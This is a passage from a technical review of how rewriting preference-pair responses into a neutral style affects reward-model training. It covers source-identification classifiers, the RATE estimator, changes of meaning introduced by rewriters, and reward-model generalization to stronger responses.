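For the train pair, a neutral rewrite might use plain sentences without headings or offers of help, and neither add nor remove facts. A's answer becomes "The journey takes 3 hours 25 minutes." If B's bullets gave the departure time, arrival time and total, its answer becomes "The train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05, so the journey takes 4 hours 25 minutes." The content check confirms that B's mistake is still there. The labeler sees the two sentences in random order and picks the correct one.

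B's version is still 17 words long and A's is only seven, because B stated the two times. Cutting the times would remove content that some readers want, and adding them to A's answer would credit A with something it didn't write. A faithful rewrite therefore can't always match lengths, and the developer has to decide what counts as style.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of AI judges, uses a stricter method. GPT-4.1 writes both versions together and must make them identical except for the answer. For the train pair, this would give two seven-word sentences that differ in one digit. The method removes almost every cue, but also any differences in explanation, so it suits only questions where quality depends on a short answer.

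### Labeling before or after the rewrite

Many preference datasets already have labels, and if the text is rewritten but the labels are kept, they can still reflect the original formatting. Take 100 pairs from the earlier example, where A is right 80% of the time and B 50%. Only A is right in 40 pairs, only B is right in 10, and both are right or both wrong in the other 50. Suppose a labeler who sees the originals likes B's formatting and chooses B in all 50 tied pairs and in 10 of the 40 where only A is right. Including the 10 where only B is right, B wins 70 pairs.

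Rewriting afterwards hides the formatting but doesn't change these labels. They now favor the right answer in only 40 of the 50 pairs where exactly one answer is right, which weakens the training signal for correctness. Any trace of B that survives the rewrite also predicts 70% of all the labels, and it may be the only predictor in the even pairs.

If the labeler sees only the rewrites, every pair with one right answer can get the correct label, and the even pairs get random labels. A then wins about 65 of 100 pairs, so its identity still predicts the label, but now because A is right more often. The even pairs also act as ties, which helps only to the extent that some difference in style survives the rewriting.

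A developer could also label the rewrites and then train on the originals. This keeps the labeler's taste in style from affecting the labels, and it keeps the training text natural. But B's bullets would still be on the losing side about 65% of the time, so the reward model could learn the reverse shortcut of penalizing bullets.

### Rewriting one side or both

Rewriting only the rejected side leaves a construction signature, just as planting an error can.

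Rewriting only one answer in a pair can affect AI judges unpredictably. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models judge answers to questions about long texts, including their own answers. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize or prefer it. They then had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer into its own style, which should have removed the remaining differences in style, but the judge's preference for its own wrong answer grew.

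Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style was removed as a cue, the judge favored the answer it agreed with. That is plausible, and no rewrite that keeps the content can prevent it. But only the competitor's answer was paraphrased, so a small loss of quality from paraphrasing could have contributed. They had human raters check the synonym swaps for such a loss, and the raters judged the two versions equal.

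Rewriting both responses before judging has given better results. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often a judge chose its own response than a panel of strong models chose that same response. They then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in an "attractive" style. The gap fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, and from 3.3 to 1.4 with Llama-3.1-70B. With 500 prompts, the change for the 70B model could be due to chance. The change for the 8B model is large, but a rewrite that made the responses harder to tell apart would also shrink this measure, by drawing both win rates toward 50%. Chen, Wang and colleagues give evidence that the content changed little.

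In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), human experts also reviewed rewritten text. A language model put research ideas from humans and AI into one format, and the experts then reviewed them blind. The paper warns that the rewriting could change the ideas themselves.

None of these studies trained a reward model. No one appears to have published an experiment comparing a reward model trained on the original pairs with one trained on pairs in which both responses were rewritten into one neutral style before labeling. The closest evidence comes from three methods that use rewritten text in other ways during reward-model training.

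### Three training methods that use rewritten text

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* adds counterfactual pairs to the Skywork preference data. It starts from pairs in which neither response shows a particular bias, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to add the bias, and the new pair keeps the original winner as the preferred response and uses the rewrite as the rejected one. In the test pairs, by contrast, both responses are rewrites. GPT-4o first adds the bias to a response, then rewrites the result without it.

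Fine-tuning on the new pairs hardly changed RewardBench scores. Average disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though the change varied widely by bias. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and other structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before fine-tuning, the reward models had favored structure about as much as people did and sycophancy somewhat less, so further training against these features overcorrected. With only 100 test pairs per bias, the smaller changes are uncertain.

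Paraphrases can also teach a reward model to give the same content the same score. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, used responses with human ratings s and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write a paraphrase ỹ of each response y. Their loss is

(r(x,y) − s)² + α · (r(x,y) − r(x,ỹ))²,

with α = 10. The second term penalizes any difference between the two scores. For comparison, they trained another reward model that treated the paraphrases as extra examples with the same ratings. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench before and after 28 kinds of transformation, from paraphrases and typos to changes in answer format.

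| Category | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

Consistency training lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On the transformed pairs, it raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.3 points in three categories and lowered it by 2.2 in Safety. Some of the accuracy lost on the original pairs may have depended on cues. In RewardBench's math pairs, for example, every correct answer is in a LaTeX box and every wrong one follows a markdown heading. Swapping the two formats can cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

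The new reward model also led to better output, as judged by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the same model that had written the training paraphrases. The judge preferred the new reward model's results to the ordinary one's in up to 59% of comparisons. These comparisons covered responses the reward models chose from sets of 64 and responses from policies trained on those choices.

The third method uses altered text only to decide how much each pair should count. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, apply fixed rules to strip formatting, padding and stock phrases from the preferred response. During training, they measure how much this changes the score difference between the two responses. The pair's weight in the loss is

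max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity),

where sensitivity is the average size of the change plus a penalty whenever the preference flips. If a lead of 2.0 points shrinks to 1.5 without the formatting, the pair counts half. The formula ignores how large the lead was to begin with, so a drop from 10 to 9 reduces the weight all the way to 0.1.

Scores on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model based on Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one based on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on the easy comparisons stayed within 0.2 points, and overall scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 rose by 0.1 to 2.6 points. Even with the weighting, the reward models do little better than chance when style and correctness conflict. When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, the smaller model did worse than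 with no weighting. The method never alters the rejected response, so it can miss a cue that appears only there.

### A reward model that has seen only one style

Augmentation trains a reward model on the same content in several styles, while normalization rewrites all responses into one style. In the toy model with a quality weight a and a source weight b, the consistency loss penalizes any effect of b on the score, which pushes b toward zero. Normalization makes the two responses in each pair alike in style, so training leaves b unchanged, as it does with same-generator pairs. In the counterfactual pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the response with the added feature always loses, which pushes that feature's weight below zero if training continues long enough. This is consistent with the overcorrection for structure and sycophancy.

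The difference matters once a policy is in training, because its output has headings, lists and a tone of its own. Results from Zhang and colleagues, whose filtered data contained no preference pairs with bold text or lists, hint at the effect. One reward model trained on this data preferred bold text in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, and another in 49.0%. With so few pairs, both figures are compatible with a weak preference or none. Yet after DPO on responses labeled by the first model, the policy used more bold text and lists than before. The reward model may have inherited a slight preference for them from its base model, or the better responses may have been the more structured ones.

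Ordinary reward models performed well on paraphrased responses in tests by Ma and colleagues, but those models had presumably been trained on text in many styles. For a reward model trained on a single style, the change would be the opposite, from uniform training text to varied text.

A developer could avoid the mismatch by also rewriting the policy's responses before scoring them. That adds a generation step for every response, and the rewriter may correct some of the policy's mistakes. If it corrects one wrong answer in ten, a policy that is right 60% of the time is scored as if it were right 64% of the time. The reward also stops depending on the policy's own layout, so only the KL term keeps its formatting readable.

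Another option is to train mainly on normalized pairs and add some of the restyled-copy ties suggested earlier. *RM-Bench* has three versions of each response, which would make it a convenient test. One could train a reward model only on short plain text, then check whether it still picks the correct answer when both responses use markdown and when only the wrong one uses it.

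## Measurements of what rewriting removes, keeps and adds

A developer can examine rewritten text before training a reward model on it. The main checks are whether a classifier can still identify which model wrote each response, whether the rewriter changed the content, and whether it added patterns of its own.

### Naming the source after a rewrite

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each of 13 models in three groups: five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four smaller instruction-tuned models, and the base versions of those four. Within each group, they trained a neural network on 10,000 responses per model to identify which model wrote a response, and tested it on the rest. They then had another model, such as GPT-4o mini, rewrite the responses, and trained new classifiers on the rewrites.

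| Text | Five chat models | Four instruction-tuned models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Chance | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Training a new classifier on the rewritten text matters because one trained on the original text may fail only because the rewrites look unfamiliar. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting can even make one model's text look like that of another chosen model, so a drop in the old classifier's accuracy may only mean that the source is disguised.

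Sun and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in meaning, since it survives a change of wording. Layout could also explain part of it, because a paraphrase can keep the original's lists, length and order of points. When they replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only the markdown, a classifier still identified the source of 73.1% of the chat responses. Word choice was more revealing, with accuracy of 88.9% after they removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the remaining words. These cues overlap so much that removing one makes little difference. Telling the instruction-tuned models to answer in plain text lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

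Summarizing removes most of the wording and layout, and the remaining source cues probably come largely from which points a model covers and in how much depth. Those differences can be part of a response's quality, so a good rewrite should keep them.

### A stronger normalizer

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, using 799 prompts and eight newer models from different families. GPT-4o mini paraphrased every response. A program then cut up to 15 words from each end and removed markdown, capitalization, punctuation and symbols. The table shows how often a simple classifier identified the right model, where chance is 12.5%.

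| Text | From layout, length and punctuation | From words and character sequences | From all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Stripped | 25.6% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased | 48.1% | 68.2% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased and stripped | 23.1% | 53.9% | 55.9% |

Paraphrasing hardly affected the layout cues, which isn't surprising because the prompt told GPT-4o mini to keep the original's tone, formality and list structure. A style-normalizing rewrite designed for preference data would change those features, so it might remove more cues than these paraphrases did, but neither study tested one.

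The 55.9% accuracy is for choosing among eight models, and naming the source is easier in a preference pair. If the classifier's scores for the eight models are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the same signal would give about 86% accuracy with two candidate generators, and about 93% if the classifier could compare one response from each. A reward model could easily learn a cue that strong if the cue predicted the labels.

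Closely related models are harder to distinguish even before rewriting. Accuracy in distinguishing Llama-3.1-8B from Llama-3.1-70B fell from 62.1% to 54.7% after paraphrasing and stripping (chance is 50%).

Judges may also respond to what remains after rewriting. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had both responses rewritten in a humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's preference for its own responses fell only from 8.4 to 5.9 percentage points. Some of the remaining preference may come from agreement with the content rather than recognition of a style.

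### RATE and the second rewrite

Researchers can also use rewriting to test which features a reward model rewards. They change one attribute of a response, such as its length, and compare the scores of the two versions. But a rewriter usually changes other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change only whether a movie review began with a vowel, and GPT-4o also corrected the typos.

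Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. Write R for the reward, Re(y,1) for a rewrite of response y that has the attribute, and Re(y,0) for one that lacks it. If the original has the attribute, the estimated effect is

δ = R(Re(Re(y,0),1)) − R(Re(y,0)).

If the original lacks it, the estimate is

δ = R(Re(y,1)) − R(Re(Re(y,1),0)).

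RATE averages δ over all responses. Both texts in each comparison have been through the rewriter, so they should share its side effects.

Two of the movie reviews show how comparing an original with its rewrite differs from RATE, which compares two rewrites. The first review began with a vowel, was full of typos and scored −7.6. Its rewrite began with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6. Rewriting that version to begin with a vowel again also gave −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while RATE gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The second review began with a consonant and had no typos. The original and its two successive rewrites scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1, so the single-rewrite estimate is 0 and RATE's is −0.1. Averaged over both reviews, the single-rewrite estimate is −1.0 and RATE's is −0.05. The true effect should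 be close to zero.

In the full experiment, the researchers added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

For several leading reward models, RATE also gave a much smaller estimate of length's effect than a simple comparison of the average scores of long and short responses. Much of the apparent length bias may therefore come from other differences between those responses. One reward model, from the company NCSOFT, was meant to correct an earlier model's biases, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, it had improved less on length than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalize complexity. These estimates still depend on the rewriter, which can lengthen a response with either useful detail or filler.

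### Responses that start at different distances

RATE's guarantee assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. RATE also compares two texts that come from the same original. The responses in a mixed-generator pair have different origins, so when both are rewritten, the side effects cancel only if the rewriter brings both responses to the same endpoint.

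Rewriting can remove some differences between texts almost entirely. In the typo experiment, only one group of reviews had typos, and GPT-4o corrected nearly all of them. Rewriting can remove headings just as completely. With tone, vocabulary and the order of points, it is less clear when a difference has been removed, and the classifier results suggest that rewritten responses keep traces of the originals.

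Suppose A's responses are one unit from the target style and B's are five, and each rewrite covers 80% of the remaining distance. After one rewrite, A is 0.2 units away and B is 1.0, so a style gap remains. A's text has moved 0.8 units and B's has moved 4. If every unit of change has a 2% risk of altering a fact, about 8% of B's responses contain an altered fact, compared with under 2% of A's. Labelers who compare the rewrites will favor A partly because the rewriter altered more facts in B's responses. A second rewrite shrinks the style gap but alters more facts, again mostly in B's responses.

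A developer can test for this by rewriting a sample twice with the same prompt. If the second rewrite noticeably changes B's layout or reward scores but not A's, the first did not fully convert B to the target style. The test is cheap; Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 movie reviews twice.

### Changes of meaning

A model can change what a text claims even when asked for only light editing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison.

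The study measured meaning using sentence embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers. The models' revisions shifted the essays' embeddings further than the students' own revisions did, and in a common direction. Embeddings also reflect wording, so not all of this shift is a change in meaning. The models had received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged larger edits.

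Kaliutau (2026) found in *Same Change, Different Meaning* that using another model to check rewrites can fail badly. He made one change in each of 80 passages, such as turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". Four judge models then decided whether the meaning was the same. In one condition the rest of the passage was unchanged, and in another Gemma 4 31B had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the passage.

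| Judge | Only the planted change | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The checklist required the judge to compare every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim. It prevented most of the errors, but it may also make judges reject good rewrites. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed. Kaliutau didn't test how often the checklist leads judges to reject faithful full paraphrases, a rate that matters more for preference data.

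In the same study, 20 of the 24 Gemma rewrites reviewed had a possible shift in meaning beyond the planted change, although Gemma was prompted to keep all facts and qualifications. The sample is small, and fitting the text around an altered sentence may have caused some of the shifts.

Rewriting preference data requires an explicit rule for what counts as a change. Under the annotation guidelines in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a rewrite fails if it adds, removes or changes a factual detail, such as a number or the direction of a comparison. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a checker lists the discrepancies between a rewritten proof and the original, and the rewriter gets up to three attempts. The pipeline then continues even if the checker still finds discrepancies. If a rewrite in a preference pair still fails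 after retries, dropping both responses would be safer.

### Errors the rewriter corrects

Rewriting can also make a bad response better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend planted errors in strong answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by reversing cause and effect. They then asked two models to improve the answers without telling them about the errors. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors, and the smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7%.

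A model would probably make fewer corrections if asked to restyle a response than if asked to improve it. Gemini may also have found the errors more easily because it had planted them. Still, GPT-4o's typo corrections show that a rewriter may fix mistakes without being asked.

These rates would greatly reduce the quality contrast in the train example. There, A is right 80% of the time and B 50%, and exactly one response is right in 50% of pairs. If the rewriter independently corrected 42.7% of the wrong answers, that share would fall to 34%. If it corrected 86.3%, the share would fall to 9%.

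The errors that remain are also likely to be hard to judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues let the models try again with feedback about the error, then looked at the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that revision in 80.9% of these cases when Qwen was the reviser, but in only 54.6% when Gemini 3 Flash was. A strong rewriter may therefore leave mainly pairs that an AI judge has trouble labeling.

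One possible safeguard is to hide the user's question from the rewriter. Given only "The journey takes 4 hours 25 minutes," it can't detect that the answer is wrong. This wouldn't help if the response also gave the departure and arrival times, and some responses are hard to rewrite faithfully without the question.

### The rewriter's style and the style that users want

Models that rewrite text leave traces of their own style in it. In one test by Modarres and colleagues, a classifier had to identify which of eight models had carried out a rewriting or editing task. It was right 36% of the time, well above the 12.5% expected by chance. Its accuracy was 85% for explanations and 95% for arguments and advice, tasks that leave a model more room for its own habits. If one rewriter handles both responses, its style appears in both and can't predict the label by itself.

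The rewriter's own style can also affect some responses more than others. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well classifiers could infer an author's native language from academic writing. After models rewrote the texts, recall for British English fell to as low as 11%, while recall for American English rose. A rewriter that favors American English would change a British-sounding response more than an American-sounding one.

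Asking for varied wording can make two responses less alike. In the paraphrase test by Ma and colleagues, the average word overlap between the two responses fell from 0.40 to 0.34. They wanted to remove telltale phrases rather than to create a common style, but the result shows that paraphrasing and normalizing can work against each other.

Rewriting responses into a common style may also remove things users like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that when only one response in a pair used lists or similar structure, people preferred it 65.5% of the time in a sample of the Skywork preference data. Structured responses may have been better in other ways too, but people also liked structure in the study's test pairs, which used RATE's double rewriting to isolate such features. Turning every list into plain paragraphs would therefore remove some real quality.

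Tone can matter as well, at least for creative-writing prompts, where it is part of what the labeler should judge. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites evidence that even grammar-only prompts make personal writing more formal and impersonal. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who used a language model heavily to write an essay were more likely to call the result less creative and unlike their own voice. They chose how much to use the model, so they may have differed from the other participants to begin with.

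### An audit before and after rewriting

These measurements suggest an audit with three parts, each run on both the originals and the rewrites.

| Measurement | On the originals | On the rewrites | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier | Train it to name the generator | Train a new one on the rewritten text | High accuracy on pairs of equal quality |
| Content check | Record correct and incorrect claims | Count errors corrected, introduced or left alone | Rates that differ between generators |
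| Relabeled sample | Have people label it twice | Have people label the same pairs once | More disagreement than between the two original labelings |

A classifier can score above 50% even when the rewrite has removed every style cue. In the train example, it could be right in 65% of pairs by guessing that A wrote the correct answer whenever only one answer is correct. The developer should therefore also test it on pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, where its accuracy should be close to 50% if the style cues are gone. The classifier also needs enough training data. Sun and colleagues saw accuracy improve up to about 10,000 responses per model, so a classifier's failure after training on a few hundred examples is weak evidence that the cues are gone.

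An answer key, where one exists, gives the clearest results for the content check. Without one, the developer can use a model with a checklist and measure its mistakes by adding test rewrites with a planted change, as in Kaliutau's study, and paraphrases that people have confirmed are faithful. It also helps to count how many pairs the check removes for each combination of generators. If one generator's responses fail more often because they needed more rewriting, the filter will remove many of the pairs in which the styles differed most.

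No published study appears to report how often people's preferences reverse after both responses are rewritten. Measuring this requires a baseline, because labelers sometimes disagree even about the same text. Suppose 400 original pairs are each labeled twice and the two labels differ on 20% of them, while the labels for the originals and their rewrites differ on 30%. The 10-point difference is about three times its sampling error, so it probably reflects the rewriting.

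A reversed label can be an improvement, as when the labeler first chose B's wrong answer because of its bullets. If the rewriter corrected B's answer, the pair no longer contrasts a right answer with a wrong one, and the developer should drop it. If the labeler first preferred an answer because its table made it easier to use, the rewrite removed something valuable, and the target style should allow tables. The developer can usually tell these cases apart by reading the reversed pairs alongside their originals.

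## Tests on responses stronger than any in the training data

Training pairs from a single generator contain almost no comparisons between two excellent responses. Suppose the quality of A's responses is normally distributed and a developer collects 50,000 pairs from A. The expected number of pairs in which both responses are more than three standard deviations above A's mean is 0.09. A reward model trained only on A's pairs will therefore probably have no examples of how to rank two such responses, but a generator whose mean is three standard deviations higher produces such pairs a quarter of the time.

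This matters once training succeeds, because the improved policy writes more of the responses that the pairs left out. It matters more when a developer replaces the policy with a newer model and keeps the old reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the resulting difference in accuracy the reward-model generalization gap. Even unlimited pairs from A may not close this gap. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, if a reward model can't match human preferences exactly, it learns the closest fit for its training responses, which generally isn't the closest fit for the improved policy's responses.

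### Three causes of the same low score

Suppose the train that leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05 also crosses into a time zone one hour ahead, so the journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes. Generator A always overlooks the time zone, while a stronger generator, C, usually accounts for it. A reward model trained on A's pairs could rank C's responses badly for three reasons.

A response may be better than any in the training data. In A's pairs, the best answer was always the plain difference between the two times, so the reward model scores 2 hours 25 minutes as an arithmetic mistake.

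The style may be unfamiliar to the reward model. If C puts its working in a table and A never uses tables, the table may affect the reward model's score for reasons unrelated to the answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats this as a separate kind of shift and gives the example of a reward model that is trained on Qwen-style text and then scores Llama's output.

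The error may also be too subtle for a small reward model to detect, whatever pairs it trained on. For example, one of C's responses might adjust for the time zone in the wrong direction and get 4 hours 25 minutes, and the model may be unable to work out the right direction.

Low accuracy on C's pairs doesn't show which of the three causes is responsible, and each has a different fix. The fix for the first is better responses in the training data, for the second more varied styles, and for the third a more capable evaluator or a reference answer.

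### A strength-limited test

A test can separate the causes by limiting how strong the training responses are and varying style on its own.

1. Choose a weak generator A and a strong generator C from one model family, so that their styles are fairly close. Measure their strength on questions with an answer key.
2. Train one reward model on A's same-generator pairs and another on C's. Match the number of pairs, the labeling method and the average quality contrast.
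3. Test both on new pairs from C, each with one right and one wrong answer.
4. Rewrite some of C's test pairs in A's style and some of A's in C's style, always changing both responses.

If a single cause is responsible, the results should look like this. The first two result columns are for the reward model trained on A.

| Cause | A's pairs in C's style | C's pairs in A's style | C's pairs, reward model trained on C |
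|---|---|---|---|
| Quality beyond the training range | Accurate | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| Unfamiliar style | Inaccurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Errors too subtle | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

The answer key guards against a rewriter that corrects C's mistakes. Without a key, labels for strong responses will probably be less reliable, and that alone lowers measured accuracy. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 85%. The developer should therefore have people label a sample twice. The test needs nearly 1,400 pairs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65%. Repeating it with a second strong generator from another family would show whether the result depends on the choice of C.

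No published study appears to have run the whole test. *RMGAP* (2026) shows that a benchmark can vary style alone, with correctness held fixed. It checks whether reward models can follow different stylistic preferences, and the best of 24 models ranked 70% of pairs correctly. Evidence about response strength comes mainly from research on the top of the reward scale.

### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

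Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derived how much damage a reward model's errors do, depending on where they occur. They place the starting policy's responses on a scale from 0 to 1 by true quality. A function f turns true quality into the reward model's score, changing the order of the responses but not the overall distribution of scores. After reinforcement learning with KL penalty β, the chance that a new response beats one from the starting policy is

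win rate = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

The factor e^(u/β) gives the highest scores by far the most weight. The KL distance from the starting policy depends only on β, so different reward models are compared at the same distance. The formula gives these win rates:

| Reward model | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks everything correctly | 77% | 90% | 98% |
| Reverses the bottom half | 75% | 90% | 98% |
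| Reverses the top half | 63% | 60% | 52% |
| Ranks only the top 10% correctly, reverses the rest | 47% | 64% | 97% |

The reward model's errors in ranking the bottom half of responses hardly matter, but errors in the top half eventually make the policy worse as optimization gets stronger. Assuming an exactly reversed ranking is extreme, but a reward model trained on ordinary pairs is most likely to be wrong about the best responses, of which it has the fewest examples.

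Developers could take excellent responses from a stronger model instead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried this with medical questions, using Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy. They trained one reward model on pairs written by the policy, one on pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one on both sets. GPT-4.1 labeled all the pairs and compared the trained policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the fully trained version of the same model. HealthBench scores answers against criteria written by experts.

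They compared these reward models with rubrics. GPT-4.1 lists yes-or-no criteria for each question and weights each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets.

| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Reward model, policy's own pairs | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, Gemini's pairs | 22.4% | 0.280 |
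| Reward model, both sets | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Same, with responses from 16 leading models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Gemini's pairs produced a worse policy than the policy's own pairs did. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features. Those features can't include a cue to which generator wrote a response, because one model wrote both responses in every pair. The opposite coverage problem is at least as plausible, since a reward model trained only on Gemini's answers then had to rank those of a much weaker policy. The paper doesn't report the reward models' accuracy on either generator's pairs, which would help decide between the two explanations. Using both sets doubled the number of pairs and raised the win rate by four points, about twice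 its sampling error, but didn't improve the HealthBench score.

Refinement made the rubrics more useful for comparing the highest-scoring responses. GPT-4.1 compares the top two responses under the current rubric and adds criteria that distinguish them. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot near the brain and tied at 18 of 20 points. The revised rubric also included a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned, and the scores became 25 and 22 of 27.

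The researchers tried the same rubrics on pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base and from the stronger Qwen3-8B, which comes close to a test of strength. Rubrics written from the question alone agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66.2% of the base model's pairs and 40.3% of the stronger model's. Ties counted as errors, whereas Razin and colleagues count a tie as half right, so the 40.3% isn't evidence of ranking worse than chance. Many strong answers probably tied because they met all the same criteria. After the rubrics were refined with four excellent pairs, agreement rose to 68.9% and 49.2%, so most of the improvement came on the stronger responses. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which may inflate the win rates, but the HealthBench scores rose too.

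### Distribution shift in 2024

Earlier work tested reward models on unfamiliar responses without separating the responses' strength from their style. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* trained reward models on three preference datasets and tested each model on the other two datasets. The table gives the accuracy of the explicit reward models based on Gemma-2B.

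| Training data | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

Comparing results within a column keeps the test pairs the same. The reward model trained on HH-RLHF, whose responses come mainly from one generator, was 14 points behind on UltraFeedback and 7 behind on Chatbot Arena. Limited coverage might contribute to these gaps, but having many generators wasn't enough to prevent one, since the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena's 20 generators was also 12 points behind on UltraFeedback. The datasets also differ in prompts and labelers.

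In a second experiment, the researchers kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from two versions of Llama-3-8B, and used GPT-4 to label the new pairs. DPO's implicit reward models were again less accurate than explicit ones. Across all the shifts they tested, the average difference was 3 points and the largest was 7. Two further rounds of DPO raised a policy's AlpacaEval win rate from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

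### Held-out accuracy and usefulness in training

A reward model can also improve on test pairs from its training dataset while getting worse on other data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained large reward models on labels from smaller ones. One based on Qwen3-8B was 0.3 points more accurate than its small teacher on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but 2.6 points less accurate on another dataset about helpfulness. This happened despite a penalty that was meant to improve transfer and often did.

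Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied such a mismatch in policy training in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their judges were Qwen3 models that compared two short stories, some giving only a verdict and others reasoning in writing first. The judges were trained on pairs of stories by people on Reddit, labeled by a 32-billion-parameter reference judge that had learned from readers' votes. The policy then wrote two new stories per prompt, the smaller judge picked one, and DPO updated the policy.

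At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge on held-out human stories more often than the verdict-only judges did. But the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the same reference judge. At their peaks, the policies differed by 126 Elo points on average, a win rate of about 67% for the better one. More training on the human stories could also make a judge less useful. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3% between two checkpoints, but the earlier checkpoint trained a better policy.

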